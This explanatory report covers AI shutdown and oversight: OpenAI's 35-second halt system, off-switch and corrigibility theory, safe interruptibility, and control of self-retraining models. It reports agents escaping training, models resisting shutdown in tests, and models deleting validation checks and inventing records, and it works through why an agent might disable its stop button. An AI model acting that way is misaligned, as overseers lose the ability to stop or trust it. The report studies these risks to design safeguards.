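4. After a stop order, Control Room refuses permission and the engine produces nothing more.

The delay comes from a cache. Engines handle so many requests that they reuse recent permissions for a short time, so a job can keep receiving output until its last permission expires. OpenAI is working to eliminate this delay.

That would make little difference to the total. In August, OpenAI set a target of 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. With the later halt system, the longest delay within these targets is:

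```
30 min (alert) + 30 min (decision) + 35 s (halt) = 60 min 35 s
```

The halt accounts for less than 1% of this time. If the booking agent had the same delays and cancelled a valid reservation every two seconds, about 1,800 passengers would lose their seats, only 17 or 18 of them during the halt. Cutting the decision time to 15 minutes would save about 25 times as much time as making the halt instantaneous.

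Alert times are also measured only from when monitoring detects something. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that in October a reviewing model checked frontier training at the end of each agent turn, and that OpenAI was moving to checks at least every 30 minutes. Even with those checks, an agent that misbehaved just after one could go undetected for almost 30 minutes before the other delays began.

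In September, the alert came faster than the target, but the response took much longer. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed to trigger, and staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If they had met the 30-minute target and then used a 35-second halt, the run would have ended about two hours sooner. Carrying out the stop may have caused some of the delay, but Mediafax also reports that OpenAI found errors in how it had interpreted some alerts and revised its procedures for intervening.

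Whether an hour is too long depends on how quickly harm develops. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents got out and more than 30 hours before the most serious stage, which would have left plenty of time to act. But the replay is a favourable test, because OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to that incident.

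OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training with no live internet access. The accompanying 35-second limit applies only to stopping a job and sets no new time for alerts or human review. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a job now stops automatically, without a human decision, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

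OpenAI could also respond to other serious alerts by pausing first and investigating afterwards, as the airline's supervisor does. The drawback is that a false alarm would pause a training run and leave expensive chips idle. Outsiders can't judge that trade-off because OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts led to interventions, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

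### What makes a stop trustworthy

A stop should not depend on the system it is meant to stop. OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs. An agent that tampered with its own job's code would still need the engine to produce its next word. Control Room also fails closed, meaning that the engines reject every request if Control Room goes down.

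Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in 2025 that today's software safeguards aren't independent enough, because they assume that someone can still cut off the machines underneath. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he calls for kill switches in the hardware. A hardware switch would be harder for a program to tamper with, but it would stop every job on the machine and could leave more work half-finished. It also wouldn't help people detect problems sooner. Monitoring still depends partly on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges doesn't always reflect its motives accurately.

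The stop must also reach every copy and sub-agent. Control Room cuts off all the models and engines working under one job identifier. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI also constantly checks for models running outside the system. But CIOL points out that the rest of the job's code may keep running after the models stop. A script an agent has already started could therefore keep deleting files without further output from the model. At the airline, the supervisor would need to withdraw the credentials of the main agent and its sub-agents, and clear any cancellations waiting in a queue.

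Regular drills reveal faults that a design review can miss, such as an automatic stop that doesn't trigger. Stopping a system takes several steps. If the alert, the reviewer, the order and the halt each work 95% of the time, all four work only about 81% of the time. A drill should therefore run from a simulated fault to a confirmed safe state, at night as well as during office hours. Even after twenty successes in a row, the failure rate could still be about 14%, so staff also need to investigate every near failure. OpenAI continuously has its strongest models try to break out of its training environment, which tests the containment but not how quickly people respond. Outside assessors may provide more evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluator METR will examine monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Apollo Research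 will have access to records of interventions.

Finally, named people need the authority to stop the system without first finding the cause. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they tried to repair it while it traded. The EU's trading rules require a firm's compliance staff to have direct access to the kill function or direct contact, at all times, with someone who has that access. OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams together, and its rule is that they should pause unless they can rule out a real problem. The airline could let any supervisor on duty suspend the agent without anyone else's agreement, but require a second person to agree before restarting it. It would also have to accept some unnecessary stops without blaming the supervisor.

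## Whether a capable system would accept being overridden

A halt like OpenAI's doesn't need a system's cooperation, but a system that plans well might prevent people from ordering one. Being stopped would keep it from finishing its task, or as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose an agent's only goal is to rebook 100 stranded passengers, and it expects a 20% chance that a supervisor will stop it after 50. If it leaves the stop button alone, it will rebook 90 on average. If it disables the button, which takes as long as two rebookings, it will rebook 98. An agent that always picks the action with the best expected result will disable the button, although nobody gave it a goal of staying switched on.

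This argument applies only to agents that can take their off switch into account and interfere with it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an exception. MuZero has no information about its off switch and no way to reach it, so people can switch it off whatever its goal. "Goal" and "prefer" here describe which options an agent reliably chooses, and imply nothing about feelings.

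Researchers also disagree about how many goals would lead to resistance. One argument that most would is based on counting outcomes. If stopping leads to one outcome and continuing can lead to nine, and an agent ranks all ten at random, there is a 90% chance that its favourite requires continuing. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more careful results of this kind in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a fact about most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that training doesn't pick goals at random. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it never encountered an albino snake in training. An agent may also have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and these can outweigh its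 reasons to keep running. Some recent models have resisted shutdown in tests, but Thorstad reports that clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated the resistance.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the agent uncertain about its goal. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

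Suppose the booking agent could move a customer to an earlier flight. It estimates a 70% chance that the change is worth +10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −15. The customer knows which it is. The agent's three options have these expected values:

```
act at once   0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15  =  2.5
switch off                            0
ask first     0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0   =  7
```

Asking is better because the customer will refuse the change if it would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and strictly better whenever the agent thinks the result could be good or bad.

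Real customers make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, she sometimes refuses a good change and sometimes accepts a bad one:

```
ask first   0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 15 × e  =  7 − 11.5e
```

Asking is better than acting only if *e*, the chance that she answers wrongly, is below 4.5/11.5, or about 0.39. If she answers by tossing a coin, asking has an expected value of 1.25 and the agent does better to act. Her answer is useful only because it depends on whether the change is good for her. An off switch that lightning might trip gives the agent no information about that, so the agent has no reason to leave the switch working.

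The error rate an agent will tolerate falls quickly as it becomes more confident:

| Agent's confidence that the change is good | Value of acting at once | Asking is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10 | Never better |

An agent that is certain whether its action is good gains nothing by asking a human, even one who never makes mistakes, and does worse by asking if the human might be wrong. Sometimes an agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

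### What happens when the agent learns

One objection is that learning removes the uncertainty. After thousands of conversations, the booking agent might be 99% sure what a customer wants. If she answers wrongly 2% of the time, it will stop asking. It might also have another source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may have an incentive to disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

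Their partial reply is that an agent that knows exactly what people want may still lack a fact those people know. The customer may have heard that the earlier flight's crew is about to strike, so her refusal is informative even to an agent that understands her wishes perfectly. They advise designers to match the agent's uncertainty to how uncertain the matter is, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one keeps asking about things it should be able to work out.

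This reply doesn't cover an agent that is confident and wrong, a case *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already described. In its example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The agent may learn which drugs work best, then resist attempts to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies them and not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

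*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a small chance of error gives an assistant reason to act without asking. The assistant, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and assumes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right, but less than 40 if it is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. Her answer could be misleading because she lies, deceives herself or is misheard.

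The game was meant to spare designers the task of specifying people's preferences correctly. Neth points out that they must instead get the agent's initial beliefs about those preferences right, which may be just as hard. He also distinguishes learning from deferring, since an agent that can hear Alice's answer and then do as it likes has good reason to listen but may ignore her refusal. Some agents may not even listen, because certain decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case can lead an agent to avoid free information that might be misleading.

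Garber et al. (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied cases in which a human and an AI have different information. Letting them share a limited amount of it never lowered their expected payoff, but could make the AI defer to the human less often. An airline therefore can't assume that an agent with better information about customers will leave more decisions to them.

### Learning from interruptions

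An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot may learn to stay indoors. The person shuts the robot down to protect it from the rain, but this also changes what it learns about the job.

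Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as an action that people force on the robot, instead of as part of its surroundings. Whether it learns to avoid interruptions then depends on its learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimated values for each action in each situation. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

```
Q-learning   reward + γ × value of the best next action
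Sarsa        reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken
```

For simplicity, suppose that γ, which sets how much later rewards count, is 1 and that each job ends after one box. Once the robot is outside, carrying is worth 1 and the forced stop is worth 0. Q-learning uses the better of the two, so it values going outside at 1 no matter how often people interrupt. Sarsa uses what happened, so its estimate settles around 0.5 and it prefers sorting. The modified Sarsa repairs this with one change: when people interrupt the robot, it uses the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the one they forced.

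The guarantee for Q-learning holds only in the limit, after the robot has tried every action in every situation repeatedly. If people stopped it every time it went outside, it would never learn what carrying a box is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the stop button fail at random, less and less often during training. They extend the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. In that proof, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps, which would be hard to accept on a dangerous machine.

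Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the approach extends easily to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models. Another limit is that an agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it again does not prepare for interruptions. If the warehouse shuts the robot down at 2 a.m. every night, the robot may be halfway through a doorway with a box when it stops. They say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

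### Compensating an agent for being switched off

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it. Such an agent must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it changes itself or builds other systems.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and sets five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. As long as nobody presses the button, it should do its normal job.

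Rewarding the agent for shutting down is harder than it sounds. Suppose its normal work is worth 100. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 150, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the agent indifferent between the two. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent receives compensation, *f*, if someone presses the button:

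```
f = expected value of normal work if nobody presses
    − expected value of shutting down if somebody presses
```

Here *f* is 100 − 20 = 80, so the agent expects 100 either way. The programmers recalculate *f* for each action the agent might take, which keeps the two sides equal when its prospects change. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button. It also won't give up any of its normal work just to make a press more or less likely.

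The compensation causes a problem when the agent builds other systems. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines. Including a stop command takes some effort and lowers the value of its normal work from 100 to 99. If it leaves the command out, the machines keep running after a shutdown, which the programmers have valued at −1,000. But the compensation then rises to 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so the agent still expects 100 if someone presses the button. It therefore leaves out the stop command to gain one unit, and it would do the same no matter how small the gain or how bad the result.

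A second problem arises because the agent acts as if nobody will press the button. Suppose its work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, the expected value is 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. Then, if nobody has pressed the button, the coin must have landed heads, so the plan's value under the formula is 10. The agent therefore arranges its own shutdown whenever it has bad luck. A similar calculation gives it a reason to remove a mechanism that would shut it down after good luck.

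Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the construction software, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent also cancels the penalty. They concluded that no proposal yet met all five requirements.

Later proposals change the reward in other ways. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) suggests making shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent that gains control of its own switch turns itself off. The main objection is that such an agent might threaten people to make them shut it down, though the paper argues this is less serious than it looks. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) bases the agent's reward on what the agent predicts it would earn by rejecting shutdown, and adds a bonus for accepting. In two small simulated environments, agents trained this way accepted shutdown in 89%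 and 92% of 64 training runs. These rates are encouraging for a first test but far too low for a safety device.

### Thornley's incomplete preferences

Thornley asked which assumptions make the shutdown problem hard. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that, under some ordinary-looking conditions, an agent that cares whether the button is pressed will try to prevent or cause the press, depending on which it prefers.

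A useful agent will usually have one of these preferences. Take an agent that looks for facts and prefers finding more of them. It might find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If its preferences are *complete*, it either prefers one option in a pair or values both exactly equally. It can then be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs, because finding more facts on one side of a tie would break it. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button. A more patient agent, which will give up more now for a later gain, will also give up more to control the button.

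In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes making the agent's preferences incomplete. He compares this to someone choosing ice cream who has no preference between pistachio and mint. She may still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley's agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. He calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

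Suppose the fact-finding agent can leave its button alone or spend some effort on blocking it:

| Option | Chance of a long run | Facts in a short run | Facts in a long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7.00 |
| Block the button | 99% | 3 | 9 | 8.94 |

An ordinary agent that maximises its average payoff blocks the shutdown button. Thornley argues that POST (preferences only between same-length trajectories), together with some further conditions, makes an agent ignore its influence on how long it runs. The agent compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long ones, and in both comparisons it does better by leaving the button alone, because blocking it uses up resources. This holds even if the agent has a bad goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If blocking used no resources, the two options would tie at each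 length and the agent would have no reason to leave the button alone.

To train such an agent, developers give it less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and keep it from seeing which lengths it chose before. It then does best by choosing lengths at random. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports that this worked well for simple agents that collect coins on a grid. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to language models.

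One objection is that someone could exploit incomplete preferences through a series of trades that leaves the agent paying for something it could have had for free. A capable agent might notice this and complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan at the start and stick to it. An engineer only needs this to be possible, even if some philosophers consider it irrational.

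Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance. On some of the grids, the agent can press a button that extends the game and gives it time to reach more coins. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer game would let it collect far more coins. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax". Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score perfectly on their measure of usefulness and still collect fewer coins, because the measure compares it only with other agents that run for the same time. The loss should matter less where people already decide how long an agent runs, as an airline could, than where the agent has to decide whether to spend another day on a task.

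Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorems imply. An agent may prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, just as his dog likes to eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing could do harm, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that gives enough weight to harm or to people's wishes will comply. Thornley doesn't want to rely on this, because developers may reward the wrong behaviour, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and nobody can yet check what it has learned. He presents POST as a third line of defence, after training the agent to do what people want and training it not to resist shutdown. How much performance to give up for POST depends on how likely the first two are to fail, which the theorems don't establish.

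### What undecidability proves

If people can't be sure that an agent will accept correction, they might try to check its program before running it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which Alfonseca and colleagues published in a journal in 2021, argues that no general check of this kind is possible. The argument uses the *halting problem*, the task of telling whether a program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

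Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, which could examine any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. Take any program P, isolated so that it can't do harm itself, and put it inside a new program:

```
run P on input x
then do something harmful
```

The new program does harm only if P finishes, so a perfect harm checker would show whether P finishes. No perfect harm checker can exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A faster computer or a more capable AI would not change this.

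The proof rules out a single procedure that is right about every possible program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm can still solve the halting problem for some inputs. For example, a program that only adds two numbers always finishes, and a shield's designers use software to examine every state of a small controller. An airline needs to check only the programs it wants to run, and it can reject any that its checker can't prove safe, though it will then reject some harmless ones.

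Engineers can also make a system easier to check by restricting it. If the operating system ends every job after an hour, nobody has to prove that a job would finish on its own. Likewise, if every refund has to pass a gate, engineers can verify the gate instead of predicting what the agent will attempt.

A language model is hard to verify because its calculations involve billions of parameters and nobody can state precisely which outputs would be harmful. Undecidability isn't the main obstacle here either, since the model produces each token with a fixed calculation that always finishes. It does become a problem when an agent can write and run any code, because no checker can be right about every program the agent might write. The airline can avoid that problem by not giving its booking agent a tool for running code.

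## Systems that retrain or replace themselves

A test of a learned model applies to one set of parameters. Retraining changes those parameters, so a limit that held for the old model may fail for the new one.

Suppose the airline uses a model to sort customers' messages and retrains it every week. Its software keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.12, because 95% of correct labels scored that high when staff tested the model. A retrained model may make fewer mistakes but spread its probabilities differently. If only 88% of correct labels now reach 0.12, the right label will be missing for 12% of messages instead of 5%, even though the threshold is the same.

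Limits outside the model carry over better when the model is replaced. A gate that rejects refunds above $500 will reject a $700 refund whichever model proposes it. But a new booking agent might learn to issue two $350 refunds instead, which the old one never did. The airline therefore has to decide which changes its systems may make without a person's approval, and what evidence it needs before a new version replaces the old one.

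### An automated retraining pipeline

Retraining starts with a *trigger*, such as a date, a certain number of new messages or a fall in accuracy. When a strike changes what an airline's customers write about, a fall in accuracy is the most useful trigger, but the airline can detect it only if staff keep labelling a sample of messages by hand.

Software then checks the new data for missing fields, duplicates and sudden changes in the mix of messages. It should also record where each label came from. If the pipeline treats the old model's label as correct unless a clerk has changed it, the new model will learn the old one's mistakes.

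Training produces a candidate model, and the pipeline compares it with the current model on messages that neither has trained on. Both models should sort the same messages, since one week's messages may be easier to sort than another's.

A candidate that passes starts with a small share of real traffic, which engineers call a *canary release*. This quickly exposes crashes and slow responses, but it is a weak test of how well the candidate serves small groups of customers. If the airline gets 10,000 messages a day and sends 5% to the candidate, only about 50 of those 500 might be in Spanish. If accuracy on Spanish messages fell from 92% to 86%, the candidate would make about seven errors a day instead of four, which could easily be chance. After ten days it would have made about 70 errors instead of 40, which is hard to explain by chance.

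Monitoring continues after the full release. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) compares it to the acceptance test with the roles reversed, because one model now faces a series of new datasets. If accuracy falls too far, the pipeline reinstates the previous version, which is called a *rollback*. This works only if the airline has also kept the settings and data formats that version needs. At Knight Capital, going back to the old software made the fault worse. If accuracy fell because of a new kind of message, the old model may do no better.

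### The acceptance rule

The comparison needs a rule that software can apply. If *A* is a model's overall accuracy and *A*ᵍ its accuracy for group *g*, the airline's rule could be:

```
accept the candidate only if
    A(new)  ≥ 0.93                            overall minimum
    Aᵍ(new) ≥ 0.90            for every g     minimum for each group
    Aᵍ(new) ≥ Aᵍ(old) − 0.02  for every g     no large loss for any group
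    A(new)  > A(old)                          some improvement
```

The last two lines adapt a rule from *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019). The original rule accepts an update if it is no worse than the reference model on any measure, within a set margin, and better on at least one.

Suppose the latest candidate gets these results:

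| Messages | Number | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Spanish | 1,000 | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 93.8% | 95.0% |

The candidate sorts 180 more English messages correctly and 60 fewer Spanish ones. The full rule rejects it because its accuracy on Spanish messages is below 90% and has fallen by more than two points. A pipeline that checked only average accuracy would install it.

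The rule must also allow for chance. To show with 95% confidence that its accuracy on Spanish messages is above 90%, a model must score about 91.6% on a sample of 1,000, or about 95% on a sample of 100. Small groups therefore need either more labelled examples than their share of traffic would provide, or a person to judge weak evidence.

### How a test set wears out

Suppose the test has a 5% chance of passing a candidate that should fail. If the pipeline produces one such candidate a week and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

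Using the same test dataset every week is also a problem, because developers who learn which models passed will build the next one accordingly. They may end up with a model that suits the test messages better than it suits customers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this *adaptive overfitting*.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how much test data would prevent it. To measure one model's accuracy to within ε, with a probability of error no greater than δ, they need this many labelled examples:

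```
n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)
```

For a tolerance of one percentage point and an error probability δ of 1 in 10,000, the number of test examples *n* is about 46,000. If developers don't see the results, testing 32 models means dividing δ by 32, which raises *n* to about 63,000. If they learn after each test whether the model passed, there are 2³² possible sequences of passes and failures, and each could lead to a different next model. Dividing δ by 2³² raises *n* to about 157,000.

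Hiding the results from developers would thus save the airline about 94,000 labels. Accepting a tolerance of five points instead of one would reduce the number of labels needed to about 6,300, even if developers see every result. Renggli and colleagues' software counts how many times a test set has been used. When the count reaches an agreed limit, the software requests a new test set and releases the old one to developers for practice.

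Even with perfect measurements, a series of acceptable updates can add up to an unacceptable change. Feng and colleagues simulated updates to medical software judged on *sensitivity* (the share of sick patients it detects) and *specificity* (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). The rule allowed a loss of up to five points on one measure if the other improved. Each proposed model was 2.5 points worse than the last on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update satisfied the rule, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A device that started at 90% on both would be at 77.5% after 20 updates.

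This decay, which the researchers call *bio-creep*, occurred consistently when they compared each update only with the version before it. Comparing updates only with the original version keeps performance from falling far below the starting point, but it can lose later improvements. When the proposed models first improved and then alternately got worse and better, this policy did about as badly as approving every update. Feng and colleagues' own policies compare each candidate with every version approved so far and limit the expected number or proportion of wrong approvals. These policies controlled the decay without blocking many good updates.

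Those guarantees assume that the patient population stays much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses populations that change, where an update that was better last year may be worse now.

### Automated searches for a model

AutoML software searches for a model by trying many model types, input features and settings. A search for the most accurate message sorter may find one that is too slow or works badly for some customers, so the operator can add hard limits. The search then discards any candidate that exceeds a limit, whereas constrained training penalizes the program for exceeding one.

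Suppose the airline allows 50 milliseconds and $1 per 1,000 messages, and a gap of at most three points between the best-served and worst-served language groups:

| Candidate | Error rate | Time | Cost per 1,000 | Group gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 180 ms | $0.80 | 2 points | Too slow |
| B | 4.3% | 40 ms | $2.50 | 2 points | Too expensive |
| C | 4.5% | 40 ms | $0.60 | 7 points | Gap too wide |
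| D | 5.2% | 35 ms | $0.50 | 2 points | Selected |

If the software shows only candidate D, nobody at the airline will learn that waiting another 145 milliseconds would cut the error rate by almost a quarter. Customers would hardly notice that delay, so someone who saw the whole table might well relax the time limit. People can also intervene before the search by choosing the data, the limits and the types of model to try, and afterwards by rejecting the winner or choosing another candidate.

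Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, tested eight AutoML tools on hiring data and found that most did not let users override fairness decisions or meaningfully adjust fairness settings. Few had built-in ways to monitor bias after deployment, and users often could not trace fairness-related actions. Setting a fairness limit also requires a person to choose between common measures of fairness, which conflict when the groups' underlying rates differ. For example, an employer may have to choose between selecting the same share of applicants from two groups and making mistakes about each group equally often.

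Test results also quickly become less reliable when a search reuses the same data to test many candidates. If 200 candidates exceed the gap limit and each has a 5% chance of appearing to meet it, about ten will pass, and the search may select the most accurate of them. The airline should test the selected candidate again on messages the search never used.

### Change control plans for medical devices

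The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the clearest working system for approving changes in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA traditionally reviews a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes usually require another submission, which suits hardware better than software that can improve every month. In 2019 the FDA proposed that makers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. It issued final guidance in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

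A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, including the acceptance criteria. The *impact assessment* covers their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new submission. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

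Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through this process. Version 1 analysed only CT scans. Under the plan, its maker added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and kept version 1 for patients whose clinical data are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

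| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients it flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged patients who had the disease | 34 | 37 |
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The protocol required evidence that neither measure had fallen by more than ten points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so version 2 passed easily. The improvement of three patients could be due to chance, but the protocol only required evidence that the update was not much worse.

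Ten points is a generous margin for a device that detects two fifths of cases, because it would have allowed sensitivity to fall to nearly 31%. The subgroup checks were also weak. Only eight of the patients with the disease went through the fallback to version 1, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their subgroup analyses as exploratory. Among patients with well-preserved lung function, both versions had a sensitivity of just 11.8%, so the update neither worsened nor fixed that weakness. Some of the researchers work for the device's maker, and the team tested version 2 on patients it had already used to validate version 1. If the maker reuses those patients for several more versions, the results will gradually become a less reliable measure of how the device performs on new patients.

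Most makers don't have such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, and more than half of the 28 were for radiology. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* describes a research letter covering 2023 to 2025, which also found that most makers had no plan and called this a missed opportunity. Makers may go without one because a plan is useful only if they already know what they will want to change.

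The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

The main difference is that the FDA reviews every plan before the device goes on sale, while under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including most hiring tools, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A company could therefore write a loose plan, approve it and retrain its system under that plan for years before a regulator reads it.

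### Agents that do AI research

Change control plans are hard to apply to agents that do AI research. Such a plan requires someone to describe the next change in advance, and these agents are useful largely because they find changes nobody has described.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's description of its tests for AI self-improvement. A model has to find out why a research experiment failed, write faster code for an OpenAI chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and build models for data-science competitions. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for this ability. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at that level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the next level, "Critical", also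 needs them during development.

An agent that helps build a model may be able to interfere with the tests that model has to pass. The system card Mowshowitz quotes warns that a model could alter test results, supply unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Such work might look ordinary and pass review, yet weaken the safety measures of later models. Some evidence suggests that models take such steps. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that its automated auditors, which try to make models misbehave, caught models removing validation checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones.

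The agent that builds a candidate should not be able to edit the acceptance rule, the test data or the record of its own work. OpenAI's training guidelines cover part of this. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can rewrite them, penalising models that exploit flaws in their test environment, and setting thresholds that block progress if a model too often recognises that it is being tested. They also recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the software that assigns its rewards. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good but conceals what it is doing.

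### Safety cases and reviews between stages

These guidelines are a first step towards requiring a safety case for each large reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

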